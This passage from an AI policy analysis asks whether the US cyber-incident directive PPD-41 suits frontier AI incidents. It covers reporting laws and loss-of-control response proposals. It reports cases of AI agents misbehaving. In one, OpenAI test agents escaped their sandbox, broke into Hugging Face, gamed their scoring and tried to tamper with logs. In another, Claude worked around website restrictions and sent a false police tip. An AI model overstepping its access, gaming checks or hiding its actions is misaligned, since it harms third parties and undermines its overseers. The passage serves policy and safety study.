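But all three posts are mainly coordinating jobs, and holding all three does not give Clayton command of FBI agents or CISA engineers, or authority over the Commerce Department's export controls, which in effect took Anthropic's models offline over the summer. If the best response were to stop a model from running, he would still have to persuade the developer, the Commerce Department or the president. He can get advice to Trump faster, but the same people as before give the agencies their orders.

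Combining these roles means losing independent advice, since PPD-41 assumed that the official chairing disputes would not also run a lead agency. The conflict from the earlier hacked-bank example could recur after a model is stolen, if intelligence agencies wanted to follow the stolen copy quietly while CISA and the developer wanted to warn other AI companies. Clayton would have to make both arguments himself. The FBI director and the Secretary of Homeland Security could still object, but they would be opposing the president's chief adviser on intelligence, AI and cybersecurity.

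In a more routine example, the June order requires the NSA's director to consult the National Cyber Director, among others, before deciding that a model is a covered frontier model. Clayton now advises on that decision while also overseeing the NSA as head of intelligence. The Treasury must also consult the National Cyber Director about the clearinghouse, where the NSA may sometimes prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it for spying while companies want to patch it. A National Cyber Director from outside the intelligence agencies could push for the patch without opposing an agency he also oversees.

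AI developers may also be less willing to tell the Director of National Intelligence about a break-in than to tell CISA, because they hold huge numbers of their customers' private conversations. There is no public sign of such reluctance, and some developers already sell to the intelligence agencies and may not mind. But while reporting is voluntary, even slight reluctance would reduce the information the government receives.

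PPD-41's exception for military networks is a poor precedent for combining roles under Clayton, because the incidents would be on private companies' systems and Clayton would not have authority over most of the responders.

Having one official in all three posts is probably an advantage in the first hours of a theft. It becomes a disadvantage once the agencies want different things, which happened within days in the Kaseya case. The Senate could restore some of the separation by confirming Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director. But Clayton would still lead both the intelligence agencies and the task force, so if a developer wanted an early warning sent out, the same person would be in charge of AI policy and of the agencies that might prefer to wait.

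## Would an AI incident fit the cyber categories?

PPD-41 covers some AI incidents fully and others not at all, depending on whether computers or data are in danger. It doesn't matter whether a person or an AI agent caused the event.

| AI incident | Cyber incident under PPD-41? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a developer's model | Yes | The weights are information on a computer, and copying them breaches confidentiality |
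| A hacker uses a model to break into a bank | Yes | The break-in endangers the bank's systems, whatever tool the hacker chose |
| A model helps someone make a weapon | Almost never | The conversation puts no computer at risk |
| A model acts against its developer's intentions | Only if it endangers computers or data | The definition does not require a human attacker |

The theft of a model would fit the categories most easily. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights, officials would almost certainly rate the incident as significant, and each lead agency would have an obvious job. Asset response would achieve less than usual, though. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but no repair to a developer's systems would recover the stolen copy of the weights. CISA's engineers could fix the vulnerability the thieves used and warn other developers. The remaining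 danger would be what the thieves did with the model on their own machines, and only the FBI and the intelligence agencies could do anything about that.

In September 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's AI against 30 organisations, including government agencies in several countries, according to a letter from Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) to Cairncross, then National Cyber Director. Each organisation whose systems the hackers harmed would be an affected entity under PPD-41. Anthropic would not be, because nobody had broken into its systems, even though it detected and disrupted the campaign. The directive gives no role to a company whose product the attackers used. This gap is small if the company is willing to help, since a Cyber UCG can invite it, much as the Exchange group brought in Microsoft.

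An AI system's help with a weapon would fall outside PPD-41. If a chatbot explains to a user how to make a nerve agent, the FBI can investigate under the criminal laws on weapons, and the government has separate plans for chemical and biological emergencies, but CISA would have nothing to repair. PPD-41 allows a cyber incident to include a weakness in a system's internal controls, and a lawyer might stretch that to cover a chatbot's failed safeguards. But the weakness would still have to put computers or data at risk, and a nerve agent endangers people.

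Only some incidents of the last kind are cyber incidents. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network causes one even if nobody told it to break in. Misleading a user or secretly doing bad work usually does not count, although a developer might find either more worrying than a minor break-in.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the break-in. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Many of their 898 tasks were extremely hard, including 198 that no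 OpenAI model had ever solved.

OpenAI's account gives roughly this sequence:

- In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, but the people leading the security response did not know about the message board. The agents had a new one by 8 July.
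- Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face and obtained passwords and some private data.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests. It connected its agents to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to Mission Local's report on their findings, about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheat, and even tried to tamper with logs. This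 extra work was pointless because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to get past.

Some agents declined to take part and wrote that the hacking was wrong. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it treated as permission. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said no human had directed the agents' actions.

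The break-in was plainly a cyber incident under PPD-41, but it is less clear that it was a significant one. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On those facts, level 2, just below the threshold for a significant incident, seems right. But the incident was not over when Hugging Face disclosed it. Agents were still moving through OpenAI's research network, and by 19 July they had full control of a group of machines there. Officials who knew this might well have chosen level 3, but only OpenAI could have told them, and it had not yet noticed the activity.

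### Assigning the lines of effort

For the first few days the FBI would have had an ordinary case, with a victim, a log of more than 17,000 events and an unknown attacker. Then OpenAI came forward as the source. It could stop the attack by switching off its own tests, which is much easier than pursuing a gang abroad. The most useful federal step on 16 July might therefore have been to phone every large AI developer and ask whether the agents were theirs. PPD-41 does not mention such a step, but finding out who is responsible is part of threat response, so the FBI would be the natural agency to make the calls.

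After OpenAI came forward, there was much less threat response work to do. There was no outside attacker to arrest or disrupt. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", and prosecutors generally need to show intent under the hacking law. OpenAI also did some of the investigators' usual work. It found that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and it promised to notify the owners directly (OpenAI (2026)).

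OpenAI also held most of the evidence. Hugging Face's logs could show what the intruders had done, but only OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, their messages to each other and the records of their training. The training records may help to explain the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit parts of their environment when their tools didn't work, and sometimes earned rewards for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The FBI could ask OpenAI for such records or try to compel it through a court. But if prosecutors decided early that nobody had committed a crime, the bureau would have little basis for demanding them.

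Asset response has a different problem. The agents had broken into the networks of both Hugging Face and OpenAI, so both companies were affected entities. PPD-41's confidentiality rule is fair to a victim, but here it would also have protected the source of the attack. CISA would have had to consult OpenAI about how much to tell the people OpenAI's agents had harmed.

The directive also leaves a private company to decide when to restart its systems. A hospital that reconnects its servers too early mostly harms itself and its patients, so it has good reason to be careful. When OpenAI resumed testing in early July, much of the risk fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in the decision and did not know about the tests. This seems to me the point where AI incidents fit the cyber categories least well, because PPD-41 gives nobody the job of checking that the system that caused the incident is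 safe to restart.

OpenAI has since written stricter rules for itself. After one of the most serious alerts, its staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also quarantined the research model's weights and delayed some training. These measures are sensible, but no outside authority can enforce them.

CISA could still have done useful work. The agents had found unknown flaws in another company's software, and CISA could have warned other users once there was a patch. Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself but had trouble analysing the attack, because the safety filters on leading commercial AI models blocked the attackers' code. Its staff had to use an open-weight model on their own machines instead. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions. An agency that could arrange such access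 in advance would save victims time, especially small ones without the skill to run a model themselves.

Intelligence support would have mattered most between 16 and 20 July, when a foreign government was a plausible suspect. ODNI could have asked the NSA whether it had seen signs of foreign involvement. After OpenAI came forward, the unanswered questions were mostly about why the models had acted as they did, and intelligence agencies have no special way of learning that.

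METR and Redwood did some of that work, but on terms that OpenAI set. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the early signs in May and the six days before the company noticed. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated. Within those limits their findings look frank, and they wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But an official investigator would have started with the questions they had to leave out.

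### What federal agencies did

Little is publicly known about the federal response. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a report to law enforcement, which apparently went to the FBI before OpenAI got in touch. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI recognised its own agent only after reading Hugging Face's post, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI said the story contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. OpenAI says it made the connection when it contacted Hugging Face about passwords found in its own investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). In both accounts, Hugging Face disclosed the incident publicly before OpenAI knew its agent was responsible.

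The FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities but did not name them (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation (Fox Business, *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*). Kratsios has no role under PPD-41. The White House may have seen the break-in more as an AI matter than a cyber matter, or Kratsios may simply have been the official OpenAI knew.

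No agency appears to have announced a Cyber UCG. After SolarWinds, the three lead agencies announced one within days. They may have met privately about Hugging Face, or decided that the harm was too small to justify a UCG, which would be reasonable. Even so, nobody in government told other companies what to look for or whom to call if they found something similar.

In early August Cairncross and Andersen, the acting head of CISA, spoke at a security conference in Las Vegas. Cairncross wanted a flexible network of contacts between government and industry that could adapt after a breach. He argued that regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). Detailed technical rules do date quickly, but a rule about whom to tell, and how soon, does not. MeriTalk reported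 that Pete Waterman, who runs FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, said companies that cannot respond to AI attacks at machine speed should not sell to the government.

Members of Congress asked for facts that no agency had published. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee sent OpenAI a letter requesting a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had failed to detect the attack as it happened. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September and demanded internal messages by 1 October. He complained that the outside investigators had "limited visibility" into the causes and aftermath (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

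State officials have gone further. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. A coalition of attorneys general demanded more transparency. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly describes the research model as one that OpenAI had released. In November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI*. A lawsuit can force OpenAI to hand over records that METR never saw, but it is slow, and the company's lawyers have a reason to say as little as possible until it ends.

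### A false tip to the police

A less dramatic case at Anthropic shows how late an affected organization can learn of an AI incident. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

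In July, one version of Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*.

The tip probably wasn't a cyber incident, because anyone could fill in the form and the website worked as its owners intended. A wrong tip in a murder case can still waste detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion, and the police had little chance of recognising that it came from an AI. PPD-41 might well apply where Claude got around a restriction on a federal website. But its rule that agencies must notify each other applies only once one of them knows about the incident, and an agency that never noticed the visit depends on the developer to report it.

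### What the AI reporting laws require

California, New York and the European Union each have a law under which AI developers must report some incidents.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days | The governor's Office of Emergency Services |
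| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents, under a definition that late amendments brought closer to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| The EU's AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

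None of these laws requires developers to report to the FBI, CISA or ODNI. California's emergency office may forward a report to the federal government but does not have to. CISA's reporting rule is unfinished, so for now a developer can comply with every AI reporting law that applies to it without telling any of PPD-41's lead agencies.

California's law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the emergency office said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Nobody had been killed or injured, and the damage was far below what the law counts as a catastrophe, which the California Assembly describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law could otherwise have applied only through its provision on models that deceive their developers to get around controls. That provision requires a material rise in the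 risk of catastrophe and exempts tests designed to bring out such deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would fake their logs. The state could therefore have read the exemption more narrowly, so that it did not cover this test, but it would still have had to show the higher risk.

The office also said that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable, since a stolen laptop doesn't need a report. But most people would expect an AI safety law to cover an event like seven hundred agents breaking into another firm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong. He later told Mission Local that an earlier bill of his, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident.

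OpenAI had opposed that earlier bill. It now wants California to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would close the gap that OpenAI's own agents revealed, but it would help the state respond only if California also required the findings to be reported.

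The state does receive some information about unreleased models. As the law firm O'Melveny explains, large developers must regularly send the emergency office their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law. But officials may not be told when something a developer expected to go wrong actually happens.

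The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 defined reportable incidents more broadly, including any that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had followed. Its examples included a model acting without a user's request and the theft or "escape" of a model, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The Hugging Face attack would probably have met that test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after agreeing on amendments that moved it towards California's law, so the original wording is a poor guide to what companies will have to report next year.

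Voluntary disclosure worked quite well in July. OpenAI went public two days after its security alert, much sooner than California's 15-day limit would have required, though Hugging Face had already published. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had got into three outside organisations, and Meta reported similar cases, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September Reuters connected OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents had taken over a German website. KQED noted in July that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often such incidents happened. The later disclosures raised the number of known incidents but did not establish how often they occur.

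### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Even a broad law can miss incidents if its criteria are badly designed. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria from AI laws and from rules in fields such as public health, finance and aviation, then applied them to ten documented incidents. An assessor first checks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident is on a short list that always needs urgent attention: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of weights, and a developer's loss of control. Later criteria cover links to earlier incidents, severity, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses. The assessor then escalates the incident for international coordination, sends an alert to share information, or discards the incident.

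| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Chinese state hackers' use of Claude; mass production of sexualised fake images with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; a Russian effort to plant disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work |
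| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israel's reported use of AI for military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best on sudden, serious events in which AI plainly played a part, such as the Chinese hacking campaign. That is also the kind of event PPD-41 handles best. Gomez and colleagues trace the harder cases to four features of current laws that lead officials to miss incidents:

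- The laws mostly wait for confirmed harm. A developer can see someone copy its weights but may never learn what the thieves did with them. Health officials avoid this problem with diseases such as smallpox, where countries must report a single case at once.
- They assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each might rate as a moderate harm, and only the total is severe. European financial rules already require firms to add up related computer failures with the same cause.
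- Some thresholds are impossible to apply. A developer cannot easily tell from its own data whether a model has infringed an EU law protecting fundamental rights. California's figures are clear but leave out serious incidents below them.
- They look for an event with a beginning and an end. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking while using ChatGPT, and that harm has no starting date.

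PPD-41 shares the last feature, since a Cyber UCG handles a single incident and would be useless for a harm that continues every week. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues recommend measuring the normal rate and escalating when it rises sharply, as banks do with fraud losses. But people must first agree on what to count, and the developers hold nearly all the data. It would also be strange to treat half a million people at risk each week as normal.

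The study warrants caution because the same researchers wrote the criteria and judged how well they worked, using only ten incidents. Two of the five escalations also look doubtful. The fake images and the psychological harm reached no higher than level 3 in any category of harm on the study's five-point scale, while escalation on severity requires level 4. The researchers escalated them by assessing many small cases together, but they admit that other assessors might have decided differently.

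The ricin case raises another doubt, because it was discarded when nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, which is what an investigator would need to find out. Under PPD-41, an agency tells the others first and they then establish the cause together, which is safer on the first day of a possible weapons case.

The study's central explanation holds up better. Developers usually see the first signs of an incident, but they have the least reason to report them. Outsiders can see the harm but not its cause. The Hugging Face break-in fits this explanation closely, although Gomez and colleagues finished assessing the laws before it happened. Under their criteria, a loss of control would be escalated before it caused any damage. But someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognise the incident as a loss of control, and what its own team noticed in late May had not reached the people handling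 the outage in July.

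## Which parts could carry over to frontier AI, and which should not?

The parts of PPD-41 that set rules in advance, such as who leads and when the agencies meet, could carry over to AI with modest changes. Its treatment of the company at the centre of an incident could not, because the directive assumes that a private company is a victim, free to refuse help, keep quiet and restart its systems when it likes. An AI developer may be the victim of a theft, but it may also be the source of the harm, as OpenAI was in the Hugging Face break-in.

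| Part of the cyber arrangement | Verdict for AI | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Leads named in advance | Keep | Add a lead for the model itself |
| Parallel lines of effort | Keep | Add a line for containing the model, and time limits on delays |
| Automatic trigger for a joint group | Keep and widen | Act on a short list of events without waiting for harm |
| Severity scale | Keep for sizing the response | Also rate whether anyone can still stop the model |
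| Surge procedures and exercises | Keep | Include developers, cloud companies and outside experts |
| Deference to the affected company | Keep for victims only | Let an agency order a developer to pause and keep records |
| Voluntary reporting | Drop | Require reports within 24 hours |
| Coordinator without command | Change | Let the coordinator settle urgent disputes |

### What could carry over

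The FBI, CISA and ODNI, the three lead agencies, announced a joint group within three days of the SolarWinds disclosure, and nobody argued in public about who was in charge. They could do much the same work in an AI incident. But someone would also have to work out why the model acted as it did, whether other copies would do the same and how to stop them, and none of the three is responsible for that. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the obvious candidate, though it is small and depends on developers for access. President Trump could assign the job in a directive without waiting for Congress. Naming the department and letting it choose the office would be safer, since PPD-41 still assigns intelligence support to CTIIC, which ODNI decided to dismantle in 2025.

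Investigators and repair teams worked at the same time in most of the cyber cases, but victims of the Kaseya attack waited almost three weeks for a decryption key the FBI already had. Parallel work makes even more sense for AI, because an agent can do a lot of damage while one team waits for another. Suppose a developer's agent copies itself to rented servers at three cloud companies. The FBI would look for a person behind it, CISA would help the cloud companies and their customers, and ODNI would check whether a foreign government was involved. Nobody would have the job of finding out whether the developer's next model, already in training, has learned to do the same.

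CISA probably couldn't take on that job alone. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), describes malware detection and similar defences as essential but possibly insufficient once people have lost control of a model. The Kaseya case also suggests a time limit on leaving an escaped agent running. Investigators may have a good reason to watch where it goes, but an official outside their agency should have to approve the delay again every few hours.

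The White House has formed Cyber UCGs after some serious incidents but apparently not after others that did more immediate damage, such as the Colonial attack. PPD-41's one automatic trigger covers only certain infrastructure operators. For AI, the agencies should meet whenever one of a few listed events happens: the theft of a leading model's weights, a break-in by an AI agent that nobody directed, or credible evidence that a model has given serious help with a weapon of mass destruction. Any of these might cause no visible harm on the first day. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) also recommends agreeing on "triggers" for emergency plans.

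An automatic trigger will produce some false alarms. If the agencies meet by video and discover that the supposed theft was an employee's backup, a dozen officials will have lost an hour. They would stop taking the calls seriously if false alarms happened every week, so the list of events that trigger a call has to stay short.

The severity scale has given officials little certainty, since they could have rated the Sony attack at either level 1 or level 3. Rating AI incidents is harder because the damage so far is a poor guide to what comes next, as it was in the Hugging Face break-in. An AI scale therefore needs a second rating, for whether anyone can still stop the model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, analyses loss of control by degree and could be a starting point. Stolen weights might score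 low for damage at first but as badly as possible for control, because nobody can take the copy back. The scale is worth keeping for deciding how many people to send, but not for deciding whether the agencies talk to each other.

Practice has probably helped the FBI and CISA, whose staff know whom to contact, though the government never finished its detailed plan for running a Cyber UCG. For AI, the shortage of people is a bigger problem. An agency can borrow network engineers from another department, but few people in government can examine a frontier model. The Commerce Department could sign contracts with outside specialists and get them security clearances before an incident. METR had to investigate OpenAI's agents on the company's terms, but a standing agreement could let the government decide what access such specialists get.

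Exercises are cheap and need no new law. CISA ran two on AI in 2024. RAND runs a series called Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence), in which participants play the Principals Committee of department heads during a frontier AI crisis. Wasil and colleagues want regular drills that would also test whether warnings reach those officials. A useful drill would make the developer the source of the harm, because the cyber agencies have had little practice at helping a company while investigating it.

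### What should change or go

Deferring to the hacked company has been fair to most cyber victims, although it left CISA waiting for Colonial's technical details while other pipelines might have been at risk. Deferring to an AI developer makes much less sense when its agents have broken into someone else's network. Responders should still let Hugging Face, as the victim, decide when to restart its own servers. But a federal agency should have the power, which only Congress can create, to order the developer to pause the model, preserve its logs and training records, and show that the model is safe before switching it back on.

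A developer that expects to be ordered to pause a profitable model may hesitate to report a problem. Congress could reduce this reluctance by giving these reports the kind of legal protection that cyber incident reports have under the 2022 reporting law, while leaving the agency free to order a pause. Orders could also expire after a few weeks unless the agency justifies them again.

Theft of a model is a harder case, since the developer is itself a victim. The developer should keep control of its own repairs, but it shouldn't have the final say on whom to warn, because most of the people a stolen copy puts at risk have no contract with the developer.

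The government learned of cyber incidents mostly when companies chose to report them, and the mandatory reporting rule that Congress ordered in 2022 is still not in force. CISA's troubles with that rule are a poor argument against mandatory reporting for AI, because many of the objections were about how many organisations it covered, and only a small number of companies train frontier models. An agency could deal with each of them directly.

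The deadline should also be shorter. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes 24 hours and notes that American nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report, depending on the incident's severity. A company can't explain much in a day, so the first report would cover only what happened, the effects and the company's response. All the lead agencies should receive it immediately, without the extra day the cyber law gives CISA to pass reports on.

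Reporting rules have to cover near misses as well. A duty to report them might have led OpenAI to give a warning in late May, well before the break-in. Developers also have to monitor their own tests, because a reporting deadline can't start until they notice something to report.

The National Cyber Director improved planning but never ran the response to an attack. A coordinator who can only persuade would have even more trouble with AI, because more agencies have a claim to be involved and an AI agent can cause harm in the hours they spend arguing. The coordinator needs some power to decide, though how much depends on who else is responsible for the problem.

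### What researchers have proposed

Researchers have written much more about preventing a loss of control than about responding to one. Gruetzemacher (2026) found very little on what to do after an AI system starts operating outside human control, and proposed a framework that covers both response (containing the system and neutralising the threat) and resilience (the infrastructure and institutions that have to exist beforehand). PPD-41 mostly belongs under response.

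Wasil and colleagues work through three scenarios: a developer loses control of a system that is speeding up its own research, a foreign state steals a model's weights, and users bypass the safeguards on a freely downloadable model to develop biological weapons. For each, they ask whether officials would find out, whether the news would reach somebody senior, and whether that person could act in time. They worry that a junior official who heard about a dangerous model might not know whom to tell, and that a senior one might not see why it mattered. Companies had much the same complaint about cyberattacks before 2016.

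Their main proposal is an AI emergency preparedness office that would forecast dangerous abilities, write plans and alert the president, modeled on the White House pandemic office that Congress created after COVID-19. They also want officials to interview AI companies' employees regularly, as inspectors do in nuclear power and aviation, and to place auditors inside the companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does at power plants. They take a more modest idea from cybersecurity, putting AI specialists on the tip lines that CISA, DHS and the FBI already run.

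In the loss-of-control scenario, Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt development, secure the weights and gather experts within 48 hours. They don't specify which agency would give the order or under what law, though they ask for clearer agency responsibilities and suggest that the new office could work them out. That is a reasonable start, but an office with no authority over the FBI or the Commerce Department might find that as hard as the National Cyber Director did.

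For stolen or published weights, they put most of the effort into prevention, because nobody can "unrelease" a model. The same problem limits what an AI version of PPD-41 could achieve after a theft.

Ortega, who works at Apollo Research, addresses a different problem, which is how a company should decide that something is an incident. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. For example, if the developer had claimed that its model could not help an amateur attack the power grid, and then found it guiding someone through an attack on a substation, it would have to report this within 24 hours, even if no power was lost.

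The test is clearer than asking whether an event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm, the wording in an international definition that Ortega criticises. But the test gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that a government body review each case before release to make sure it includes broad claims about cyber and other risks.

After a report, the agency would coordinate emergency containment if necessary. Later it could examine the model and the company's documents, find the cause and require every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Ortega borrows these powers from nuclear, aviation and laboratory safety, and almost nothing from the cyber arrangement. The best examples come from the NRC, which started a research programme after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and introduced new fire safety rules in 1980. After the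 Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it put at least two of its own staff at every plant.

Ortega's proposal covers only models that a company has released to the public. OpenAI never meant to release the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so under the proposal there would have been no national security case for the break-in to contradict, and OpenAI would have had no duty to report it. Ortega notes that the approach could extend to models in internal use, which looks essential after July. Ortega also refers only to "a government agency", without specifying whether CISA, CAISI or a new agency would hold these powers, or how it would share an incident with the FBI.

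The RAND study focuses on loss of control. Somani and colleagues found no agreement on which AI abilities could lead to it or which warning signs are best, and no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control, and developers to write escalation procedures and train with them. They also say governments should consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. Their advice is for governments generally, so they don't name a U.S. agency to lead.

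All three proposals are more useful for deciding what to do than for deciding who should do it. CNAS (2025) found a similar gap in the White House's AI Action Plan, which left questions about implementation and legal authority unanswered.

### Who should own the problem?

One reason to keep the work divided is that the FBI, CISA and the NSA have different legal powers. Merging them would either weaken the limits on each or recreate the same divisions inside a larger agency. A developer whose AI agent has just broken into a hospital's systems also needs quick help from people it trusts, and its lawyers will disclose much less if the engineer sent to help also works for the prosecutors. A merger would also take years, which is too long for AI policy.

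The cyber record strongly supports the argument about powers, because no single agency could lawfully have done all the work that exposed Salt Typhoon. The argument about trust has less support, since Colonial phoned the FBI first and Hugging Face also went to law enforcement. But both were victims with little to fear from an investigator, and none of the five cyber cases involved a company asking for help with an attack its own product had started by itself. The argument about trust could therefore still prove right for AI.

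Supporters of putting one agency in charge can reply that dividing the response only settles what happens after the harm. PPD-41 gives nobody the job of making companies prevent an incident. That gap matters less in cybersecurity, because each organisation has a strong interest in protecting its own network. A few developers build frontier models, and the harm from a developer's mistake can fall mostly on other people. One agency with inspectors, access to unreleased models and the power to stop them would know the companies before an emergency. It would also be blamed if it had ignored a warning, and the prospect of blame tends to make an agency more careful.

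Weak defences explained much of the Colonial and Salt Typhoon incidents, so the cyber record supports this argument on prevention. But it also suggests that putting an agency in charge achieves little if the agency lacks the power to act. CISA knew of weaknesses in the telephone networks but could not make anyone fix them, and the Transportation Security Administration could offer Colonial only a voluntary review. Both agencies lacked the authority to require better security, which Congress can grant without merging agencies.

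A single owner would also be a bad judge of its own mistakes. DHS never had its review board examine the government's failures over SolarWinds. Aviation, one of Ortega's models, avoids the problem by having the National Transportation Safety Board investigate crashes while the Federal Aviation Administration makes the rules. And agencies can decline quickly. CISA lost nearly a third of its staff in 2025, and the loss would have been far worse if no other agency had known how to respond to an attack.

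Another option is to keep the agencies separate and give a coordinator the authority to settle disputes between them. The FBI would still investigate and CISA would still help victims, but the coordinator could set a deadline for releasing a decryption key or require an agency to share a report by noon. An agency could appeal to the president but would have to obey in the meantime. Such a coordinator would have had to explain the Kaseya delay to the victims.

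No one had such authority in any cyber case, so the evidence for it is indirect. Kaseya supports it fairly well. The White House's decision to put the Energy Department in charge of the whole Colonial response also suggests that presidents want an overall lead when a crisis gets bad enough. SolarWinds shows the limits, because no coordinator could have made up for the time the hackers had before anyone noticed them.

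The serious objection is that a White House official who can give the FBI orders during an investigation of a large company might use that power to protect a donor or punish a critic. Congress had good reason to bar the National Cyber Director from interfering in investigations. The power should therefore cover timing, information and warnings to victims, but never whom to investigate or charge. The official who holds it should not also run one of the agencies in dispute, as Jay Clayton now does at ODNI.

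On this evidence, responsibility for responding to AI incidents should stay divided among federal agencies, with a coordinator who can break a deadlock. But prevention needs a regulator with power over developers, and PPD-41 offers no model for one.

### Three bills and the Commerce Department

Three proposals in Congress would make a specific agency responsible for prevention. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI news outlet Transformer. None is law, and any that this Congress does not pass will have to be reintroduced in January.

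The FRONTIER Act would do the most to change how agencies learn of an incident. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) set out how an emergency would go:

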